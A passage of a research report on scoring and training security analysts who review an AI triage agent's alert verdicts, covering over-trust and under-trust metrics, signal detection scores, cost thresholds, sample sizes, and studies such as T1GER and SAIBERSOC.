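Her reliance loss is (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀) = 4/8, or 0.50. Her discrimination loss is (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = 2/8, or 0.25. Most of her lost points come from following the agent too often, so the trainer might start by showing her how often it is wrong. If the discrimination loss were larger, she would need more practice checking evidence.

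Guo and colleagues also object to scoring every acceptance of a wrong AI answer alike. Following the AI when it was about as likely to be right as the person is a smaller mistake than following it against clear evidence. Designers can reduce this problem by using only AI errors that are clear from the logs.

### Skill and caution

An analyst can catch more attacks by getting better at recognising them or just by escalating more alerts. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of attack alerts that a person escalates and *F* the share of harmless alerts that the same person escalates. Then:

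*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the person tells attacks from harmless activity, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The criterion *c* is positive when the person leans towards answering "harmless" and negative when they lean towards "attack". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that the formulas assume the evidence varies by the same amount for attacks as for harmless activity.

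*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how well people detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. For alerts the agent dismissed, detecting the agent's mistakes is the same task as detecting attacks. The table applies the formulas to the emails the agent dismissed in the Microsoft trial.

| Group | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
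|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, no verdicts | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Analysts who saw the verdicts | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.49 |

The larger change is in *c*. Analysts who saw the verdicts were nearly as good as the control group at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but they leaned towards "harmless", while the control group leaned towards "malicious".

These scores were calculated from the pooled rates that Bono published; he did not report them himself. Pooling treats each group as if it were one person, and each analyst saw only one false dismissal. The difference of 0.16 in *d′* has a margin of error of roughly 0.5, so the verdicts may have reduced sensitivity or not affected it. The shift of 0.77 in *c* has a margin of about 0.3 and is much harder to attribute to chance.

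*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on other AI-assisted decisions, found a similar effect. People who got AI recommendations were about as accurate overall as people who got a different kind of AI support, but they needed less evidence before deciding.

The best value of *c* depends on how common attacks are, so a lean towards "harmless" is not always a fault. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, a study of visual perception, the value that produces the most correct answers is found by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by *d′*. For triage, these are the odds that an alert is harmless. The 95% accuracy figure that Bono gave his analysts makes the odds 19 to 1, and his four-to-one weighting of malicious emails reduces the effective odds to 19 to 4. With a *d′* of 1.18, the best *c* for earning points would have been about 1.3,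 so analysts who saw the verdicts leaned towards "harmless" too little to maximise their points.

Adding up the points leads to the same conclusion. An analyst who accepted all 20 dismissals without checking them would have earned 19 points on them. At the rates in the table, analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 18.5 and the control group about 15.7. Pay also depended on speed, which favoured accepting verdicts even more. Missing the emails was still over-trust, but the points gave analysts little reason to look for evidence against the verdict. A training exercise that uses the same points could reward over-trust when it is meant to correct it.

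*d′* has no finite value for a trainee who catches every attack, because *H* is then 1 and *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total in each rate. For the alerts that the agent dismissed, this correction gives Ben an *H* of 3.5/5, an *F* of 4.5/45 and a *d′* of 1.81. If he had also caught the fourth false dismissal, his *d′* would have been 2.56. That one alert would have raised his score by 0.75, nearly five times the gap between Bono's two groups.

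### What a missed attack costs

How readily an analyst should escalate depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose *p* is the chance that an alert belongs to an attack. Escalating it wastes effort if it is harmless, for an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false escalation). Dismissing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(missed attack). Escalation is the cheaper choice when *p* is above this threshold:

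*C*(false escalation) / [*C*(false escalation) + *C*(missed attack)]

If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as escalating a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being an attack. Even an alert the analyst thinks is 95% likely to be harmless should be escalated. Analysts can usually also keep investigating, so this threshold applies once further searches are no longer worth the time.

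The agent dismissed the alert about the accountant's inbox rule with a confidence of 0.93. If that figure were reliable, there would be a 7% chance of an attack, which is high enough to justify escalating the alert. Canale tested letting a model close an alert at a stated confidence of 0.9. That threshold would suit a SOC where a missed attack does only about nine times as much harm as a false escalation.

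A whole exercise can be scored with the same penalties, one point for each harmless alert escalated and 20 for each attack alert missed. The last column below assumes that the trainees and the agent keep the same error rates at a base rate of 1%.

| Trainee | Cost in the exercise | Cost per 10,000 alerts at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | About 1,490 |
| Ben | 25 | About 1,200 |
| Carla | 82 | About 1,080 |
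| Dan | 48 | 9,900 |

In the exercise, Ben does best by far, and even Dan, who escalates everything, beats Ana and Carla. At the lower base rate, Dan does worst and Carla slightly overtakes Ben, because Ben overrules more correct dismissals when nearly every alert is harmless. Ben would lead again if a missed attack cost more than about 25 times as much as a false escalation. He might also overrule fewer correct dismissals at work, because the exercise's designers choose harmless alerts that resemble attacks. A SOC should therefore agree on a cost ratio and a base rate before the exercise, and tell the trainees what they are.

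Agents could also build these costs into the confidence they display. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested this idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic that includes attacks. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. They then compared three displays: a bare verdict, an unadjusted confidence score, and a calibrated score with a recommendation based on the threshold. (A calibrated score of 0.9 is right about 90% of the time.) For one of their two detection models, the results were:

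| Display | When the simulated analyst escalates | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | At a score of 0.5 or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Unadjusted confidence | At a score of 0.7 or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Calibrated confidence and recommendation | At a score of 0.0909 or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

No analyst saw any of these displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the analysts with the fixed rules in the second column, so the result shows that a low threshold misses fewer attacks, which follows almost directly from the assumed costs. They also assumed that an unadjusted score would make people wait for 0.7. With their other model, the 0.7 rule barely raised the number of missed attacks (from 27,400 to 27,509) and slightly lowered the total cost.

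They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, even if that score is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0909, the rule has no effect because every alert in that range is already escalated.

Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners will judge the same alerts with all three displays. The formula is a sound way to set a scoring standard, but there is no evidence yet that displaying it improves analysts' decisions.

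### How many errors a score needs

Four false dismissals are too few to grade a trainee, though they are enough for a useful discussion. Ben missed one of four, which is consistent with a true miss rate between about 1% and 81%. An analyst with a long-run miss rate of 46%, the rate in Bono's trial, has a 37% chance of catching at least three of four.

The approximate 95% margin of error for a miss rate is 1.96 × √[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*], where *m* is the true miss rate and *n* is the number of errors the person faced. For a true rate of 46%:

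| Seeded false dismissals | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±49 percentage points |
| 10 | ±31 |
| 40 | ±15 |
| 96 | ±10 |

Measuring improvement is harder because chance affects the scores both before and after training. With 10 AI errors in each session, the margin of error on the difference is about 44 percentage points, so a fall from five misses to two could easily be luck. With 40 errors in each session, the margin is still about 22 points.

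At four false dismissals per two-hour session, a trainee would need 20 hours to face 40. The margins also assume that each error is a separate test. If one attack causes several errors, a trainee who recognises the attacker's address may catch them all at once, so the real margin is wider.

Under-trust is easier to measure than over-trust because each session contains 44 correct dismissals. Ben's under-trust rate of 9% has a margin of error of only about 8 points. A trainer can therefore tell fairly quickly that an analyst overrules too many correct verdicts, but needs much longer to establish over-trust, which does more damage.

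Trainers could pool results from a group or from several sessions. If 20 trainees each face four false dismissals, the group's miss rate is based on 80 decisions and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But if everyone faced the same four alerts, the result may not apply to other alerts. A pass mark based on a single session would mostly reflect luck, so for one person the trainer could instead report the raw count, "caught three of four", and discuss the one the trainee missed.

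### Confidence, time and evidence opened

Trainees can also record how sure they are of each decision, which can help explain their scores. The trainer can compare this confidence with how often they were right. If a trainee says she is 90% sure of each of 20 decisions and gets 15 (75%) right, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

However, a trainee can be well calibrated and still judge the AI badly. If Ana accepted every verdict and said she was 87% sure each time, her confidence would match her accuracy almost perfectly, but she would still miss four attack alerts. Confidence ratings are more useful for the alerts a trainee gets wrong. A trainee who accepted a false dismissal but was only 55% sure had some doubt and could learn to act on it, whereas one who was 95% sure didn't see a problem.

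Watching what trainees do is a better measure of their trust in the agent than asking them about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on an AI more also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

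The exercise can record that checking directly. Designers already know which records settle each alert, so they can calculate the share of those records that a trainee opened before deciding. The inbox-rule alert has two: the audit record that shows which address created the rule, and the list of other alerts from that address. A trainee who accepted the dismissal without opening either record relied entirely on the agent's conclusion. Opening both doesn't prove that the trainee understood them, as the spacecraft experiments showed, so the trainer should also ask which fact decided the case.

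Decision time is hard to interpret on its own, because a fast decision may come from skill or neglect. Trainers can learn more from it by also looking at which alerts the trainee chose to check. Trainees have time to check 15 of the 60 alerts thoroughly, and the agent is wrong about eight. Someone who picked 15 at random would check two of those eight on average. A trainee who checks six of them is good at choosing which alerts to check, even if she then misreads the evidence on one. If she spends most of her time on correct verdicts that the agent supported well, she under-trusts the agent in a way that doesn't show up in the four rates.

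### Hack The Box's operator scoring

Hack The Box, which sells hands-on security training, announced a commercial score for this skill in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* describes "Agentic Operator Competence Scoring", which is part of the company's new training for SOC analysts and penetration testers (specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses). In the analyst version, trainees use AI to review alerts, investigate suspicious activity and evaluate recommended actions.

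Hack The Box says the score covers whether people can spot flaws in an agent's reasoning, see why it recommends an action and judge when to step in, and whether they leave the AI's work alone when it needs no correction. These aims are sensible, and the last one is important because a score that rewarded only interventions would favour someone like Dan.

The public description does not explain how the company turns these aims into a score, and it does not include the number of errors each person faces or separate results for dismissals and escalations. It also reports no test of whether people get similar scores on a second attempt, or whether analysts whose colleagues consider them good at judging the AI score higher than beginners. Hack The Box calls the system proprietary, which may be why the formula is missing, but a company can publish evidence that a score is reliable without revealing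 the formula.

Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* compares teams with and without AI in a November 2025 competition. Elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster, but the strongest human team solved all 36 challenges, while the strongest AI team solved 32. These results cover speed and problem-solving, so they do not show whether the operator score can identify an analyst who accepts an agent's false dismissals.

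A SOC considering the score could ask how many false dismissals go into each analyst's result. Four or five are too few to make the score precise enough for hiring or promotion decisions, whatever formula the company uses. The SOC could also ask for results from analysts who took two versions of the test a few days apart. If their rankings changed a lot, the score would mostly reflect chance or the particular alerts in each version.

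## Testing whether the exercise improves work on real alerts

A SOC pays for such an exercise so that its analysts will miss fewer attacks on ordinary working days, but few evaluations measure whether they do. Evaluators can make four different claims, each requiring a more demanding study design than the last.

| Claim | Design it needs | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees liked the exercise | A questionnaire, plus a comparison group if the claim is that they liked it more than another exercise | They enjoyed it but learned little |
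| They scored better in the exercise | Tests of equal difficulty before and after, preferably with a comparison group | They learned the range, the attack or the designers' habits |
| They judge new cases better | Random assignment, then a later test on unseen attacks and AI mistakes, without hints | They took more care because they knew it was a test |
| They work better on live alerts later | Randomly chosen trained and untrained analysts on normal shifts, with some alerts whose right answers somebody knows | Trained analysts passed on what they had learned, or guessed which alerts were tests |

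A good result on one claim does not imply a good result on another. When Higgins and colleagues tested EduSOC, for example, confidence rose most among the management students, even though their knowledge hardly changed.

### A redesigned exercise for tier-1 analysts

*T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of an exercise that a commercial SOC uses to train tier-1 analysts. About 30 junior analysts had taken the original over 18 months. In both versions, trainees open a copy of the SOC's SIEM, loaded with two days of recorded network traffic, and work through 16 tasks to investigate one alert. The alert reports an attempt to exploit Log4j, a logging library with a flaw that lets outsiders run code on a server.

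The researchers kept the SIEM, the alert and the tasks, and changed only the teaching around them:

- **Hints.** Trainees in the original version had to ask a senior analyst for help. The new version offers written hints, each of which costs a point.
- **Feedback.** The original marked answers right or wrong at the end, and trainees could ask the senior analyst for more. The new version explains the answer after every task.
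- **Competition.** The new version adds points and an anonymous leaderboard.

The 144 participants were students at a German and a Dutch university, and only five had worked in a SOC. They attended a 90-minute lecture. A week later, they drew lots to decide which of the two versions of the exercise they would do, and had 90 minutes to finish it. They then rated the exercise and answered 12 multiple-choice questions, three on each of four subjects.

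| Measure | Original (67 students) | New version (77 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, out of 5 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Ease of following the exercise, out of 5 | 3.01 | 3.49 |
| Finished within 90 minutes | 69% | 86% |
| Average time of those who finished | 73 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Knowledge of the SOC's investigation procedure | 57% | 55% |
| Knowledge of the SIEM | 69% | 68% |
| Knowledge of this attack | 58% | 57% |
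| Ability to apply the lesson to other alerts | 54% | 44% |

The differences in motivation, ease and time were statistically significant, but the difference in how many students finished was not after the researchers corrected for testing eight outcomes. None of the four knowledge scores differed significantly, and Glas and colleagues concluded that students learned equally well from both versions.

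That conclusion is too strong, especially for the last row. By a rough calculation, the original version's true advantage could be anywhere from zero to 20 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for students' backgrounds, but the researchers discounted it because that analysis explained very little of the variation in scores. The study also had fewer than the 198 participants they wanted, so it could easily have missed a modest loss. Of the four subjects, this one is the closest to judging new cases, which is the third claim. The faster and more enjoyable version may have prepared students slightly worse for alerts they had not seen.

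Nobody took the knowledge test before the exercise, so the scores don't show how much either group learned from it, and there was no later test. The study gives good evidence that written hints and feedback can make an exercise more pleasant and save a senior analyst's time. It doesn't test judgement of AI, though Glas and colleagues suggest that future courses may need to teach analysts to evaluate an AI's reasons for labelling an alert.

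### What competition results leave open

Competitions involve far more people than most experiments. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day competition in November 2025. Among teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one.

The report's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The company calculated this by averaging the ratio of the two groups' solve rates across challenges, so a challenge that 4% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solved counts as much as one that 80% and 20% solved. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the gap was much smaller (27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams).

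Even a large gap would not show that AI caused the better results, because teams chose whether to use it. Those that chose AI may already have been more skilled, better prepared or keener to win. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that Hack The Box makes the same point about its newer competition data: "The findings do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better."

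The tasks also differed from alert triage. Each of the 36 challenges across nine fields had an answer to find, as in other capture-the-flag competitions. AI teams had their smallest advantage in forensics, probably the field closest to investigating an alert, where their solve rate was 1.68 times the human rate.

Finally, nobody tested the teams before and after training. The company warns of a "productivity illusion" in which juniors solve more with AI but can't check its output, but it doesn't report measuring how well they checked. Comparing results from different years of the competition can't replace those tests. The median time to solve a challenge fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 13.8 in 2026, but ITPro lists better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform among the company's possible explanations.

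A smaller competition shows why a change in attitude is not enough either. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, surveyed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, before and after a 24-hour event in which they could use an AI assistant. Their trust in the AI fell, which they blamed on its flawed reasoning and invented details.

This is weak evidence of healthy scepticism, because the chat records show teams handing larger and larger tasks to the AI as the event went on. Novices often wrote poor prompts, and some kept asking again in the hope of a better answer. The best autonomous AI agent would have come second overall, so the participants' prompts probably caused some of the failures they blamed on the AI. People can trust an AI less and still delegate more to it, without getting better at telling its good answers from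 its bad ones.

### SAIBERSOC

Measuring work on live alerts is hard because nobody knows the right answers. Banstola and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the analysts at the university SOC were right to accept all of the agent's verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those analysts had also volunteered to use the agent, after being briefed to treat it as decision support rather than an authority, so other analysts might behave differently.

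One solution is to plant attacks whose details the researchers know. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that also has to find rare events without a list of right answers. Its software joins recorded pieces of attacks, changes the addresses to fit the SOC's network and plays the result into the traffic the SOC monitors. It then compares analysts' reports with the known attacker, victim and methods.

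The researchers tested the method on 124 master's students, who formed 63 groups and played tier-1 analysts for 50 minutes. The groups worked on two isolated copies of a university SOC, which replayed traffic the SOC had recorded earlier. One copy used the detection software's default rules. On the other, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14% of those active) that produced alerts that didn't matter to the university, such as those about chat programs. If the method worked, it would detect the benefit of this small change.

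Both copies received the same two attacks. In the first, modelled on the Mirai malware, the attacker guessed a password and set off several serious alerts. The second exploited a flaw in the mail server Exim and set off only one.

| Result | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer irrelevant alerts (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
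| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported neither | 14 | 9 |

Removing the irrelevant alerts helped groups find the quieter attack. As the researchers had predicted, it made no significant difference to how well groups then described either attack. However, only nine groups in one condition and 17 in the other described the Exim attack, so that comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

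The experiment shows that planted attacks can reveal a change in how many attacks people find. It is less informative about false alarms, because students could send in five reports, earned a bonus for finding an attacker and lost nothing for a wrong report. They also knew that at least one attack was coming. Of the 162 reports they submitted, 114 concerned something other than an attack.

### Testing trained analysts on shift

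Rosso and colleagues say that a SOC could use the same method during live operation, and could use it to study the effect of training. They haven't tested either use. To measure over-trust, the SOC would have to plant the AI's mistake along with the attack:

1. Planners create a decoy employee and write the records an intruder would leave in every relevant log, such as failed sign-ins, a 3 a.m. login and a new inbox rule. Network traffic alone would not be enough.
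2. The alerts enter the normal queue during an ordinary shift. The analysts have agreed to unannounced tests over the coming months, but don't know when to expect them.
3. Software replaces the agent's verdict on one planted alert with a recorded false dismissal. It can't change the verdict on any real alert.
4. Analysts work as usual, and the SIEM logs what they open and decide.
5. A controller explains the test as soon as somebody escalates the alert, or at the end of the shift if nobody does.

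As in the exercise, planners also need to include harmless activity that the agent correctly dismisses. If the SOC's agent closes alerts on its own, planners should put the planted dismissal straight into the closed cases and test whether analysts find it through a spot check or a threat hunt.

The main danger is that a test could help a real attacker. Analysts might spend an hour on the simulated attack while a real intruder moves through the network, so the controller must be able to cancel the test at any time. Over several months, analysts might also start to dismiss strange alerts as "probably another test". They need a rule to treat every alert as real, and a senior person who can confirm within minutes that an alert was planted.

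Analysts may also take real action in response to a planted attack. They may block another company or send it a complaint because the attack appears to come from its address, or shut down a working server that appears to be involved. Decoy accounts and reserved addresses reduce this risk, and the controller should intercept an escalation before anyone contacts a customer or a regulator.

After the test, an agent that learns from closed cases might learn from the planted records that the decoy attack was harmless, and investigators might mistake the records for a real intrusion. The SOC should therefore mark the records with tags that neither analysts nor the agent can see, and remove the records when the test is over.

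Analysts could reasonably resent a hidden test of their work, so the SOC should agree on the rules with them first and keep individual results out of performance reviews.

### The missing trial

There appears to be no published trial that trained security analysts on an AI's triage mistakes and tested them later on new ones. The closest studies each lack an essential part:

- Bono gave professionals false dismissals but did not train them to catch such mistakes.
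- Malamas and Koutras exposed people to an AI's mistakes in a simulated SOC, but in a single session with no separate training group.
- Rajhans compared explanations of an AI's verdicts, and the study that Chowdhury and Tanvir plan would compare displays. Neither design tests training.

Research outside security gives reasons for caution. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether having people "debug" an AI to learn its weaknesses would help them rely on it more appropriately. The results did not support this, and the paper warns that showing people an AI's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson on people who ranked survival items with an assistant's help. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings.

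People may also do well with help and learn little that lasts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) measured how well people judged claims during conversations with an AI and how well they judged new claims without it. The conversations corrected beliefs but did not build a lasting skill. A triage course could have the same weakness if trainees do well only while a trainer is explaining the answers.

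### A trial that could settle the question

A trial would need working analysts from several SOCs, assigned at random to two courses of equal length. One group would practise on a range with an agent that makes seeded errors, and get feedback on those errors. The control group would do ordinary range training on the same attacks, without AI verdicts. It would also get a short introduction to the agent and a warning that the agent can be wrong, since a SOC would normally provide both. Practice with an agent that is always right would be a poor control, because it might teach analysts to over-trust the agent and make the other course look better than it is.

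Both groups would take the same three tests, one before training, one straight after it and one three months later. Each test would use new attacks and a mixture of right and wrong verdicts from the agent. Some of the agent's mistakes would be new examples of the kinds covered in the course, such as a search of the wrong hours. Others would be of kinds the course left out, such as a summary that omits a decisive detail. Analysts would not see the answers until after the last test. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn little about an AI's reliability without feedback, so taking the tests should teach the analysts little.

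The three-month delay is much longer than the week in the longest of the process-control experiments, but short enough that most analysts should still be in the job. Glas and colleagues cite reports that tier-1 analysts often stay less than a year.

The main outcome would be the share of false dismissals that analysts accept in the last test. The researchers should announce it in advance, so they can't pick whichever result looks best. They should also report under-trust, meaning how often analysts reject the AI's correct advice, because the two can move in opposite directions. In one version of the task in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted 67.8% of the AI's correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. In another, they accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

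| Result after three months | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Trained analysts accept fewer false dismissals of every kind and overrule no more right ones | The course improved their judgement |
| They accept fewer only of the kinds they practised | They learned particular mistakes, as participants did in the process-control experiments |
| They accept fewer false dismissals but overrule more right ones | At least part of the gain is extra caution |
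| They did better straight after the course but not three months later | The lesson faded, and analysts need refresher sessions |

### How many analysts the trial needs

Suppose a course cut the acceptance of false dismissals from 46%, the rate in Bono's trial, to 30%. That is slightly more than halfway to the control group's 17%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is about:

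*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.46 and *p*₂ is 0.30. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.4584 / 0.0256, or about 140 judgements. With groups of 56, the size of Bono's, a trial would detect the improvement only about 40% of the time.

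| Acceptance of false dismissals falls from 46% to | Judgements needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 1,060 |
| 35% | About 310 |
| 30% | About 140 |
| 23% | About 63 |
| 17% | About 36 |

If each analyst judged one false dismissal, the trial would need 280 analysts at the final test. If a fifth dropped out, it would have to recruit about 350, roughly twice as many as Bono did.

Having each analyst judge several false dismissals reduces that number, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions are often alike. Someone who never opens the agent's search history will tend to accept all four false dismissals she sees, so her four decisions provide little more information than one would. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if a person's decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* judgements per person, the total number of judgements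 needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

| False dismissals judged by each analyst | Analysts per group if *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.2 | If *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 46 | 56 | 88 |
| 10 | 27 | 40 | 77 |

If judgements by the same analyst have a correlation of 0.2, 56 analysts who judge four false dismissals each make 224 judgements, which are worth about 140 independent ones. Showing each analyst more alerts eventually adds little, and the trial needs at least 28 analysts per group however many alerts they see. None of the studies of security analysts reports this correlation, so a pilot would have to estimate it.

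The false dismissals should also vary between analysts, as they did in Bono's trial, which drew them from a pool of ten emails.

Few SOCs could run the trial alone. If each of the ten staff at a typical SOC reviewed one planted false dismissal a month, they would make only 120 judgements in a year. All 120 would come from the same ten people, who would be split between two groups and would probably tell one another about the tests.

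Measuring under-trust precisely enough may be even harder. Suppose again that missing an attack is 20 times as bad as escalating a harmless alert. In the earlier phishing example, the agent dismissed 1,000 emails, 50 of which were malicious. If the share of those 50 that analysts missed fell from 46% to 30%, they would catch eight more, which would outweigh up to 160 unnecessary escalations. The share of the 950 correct dismissals that analysts overruled could therefore rise by about 17 percentage points before the course did more harm than good.

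In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts and a 1% base rate, the agent made only ten false dismissals. The same improvement would catch 1.6 more of them, and an increase in under-trust of only a third of a percentage point would cancel the gain. If *ρ* were 0.1, a trial with 140 analysts per group and 20 right dismissals each would measure the change in under-trust to within about three points, which is precise enough for the phishing queue but not for this example. When attacks are that rare, a course can probably be worthwhile only if analysts recheck a few well-chosen dismissals, so the trial should also record which ones they open.
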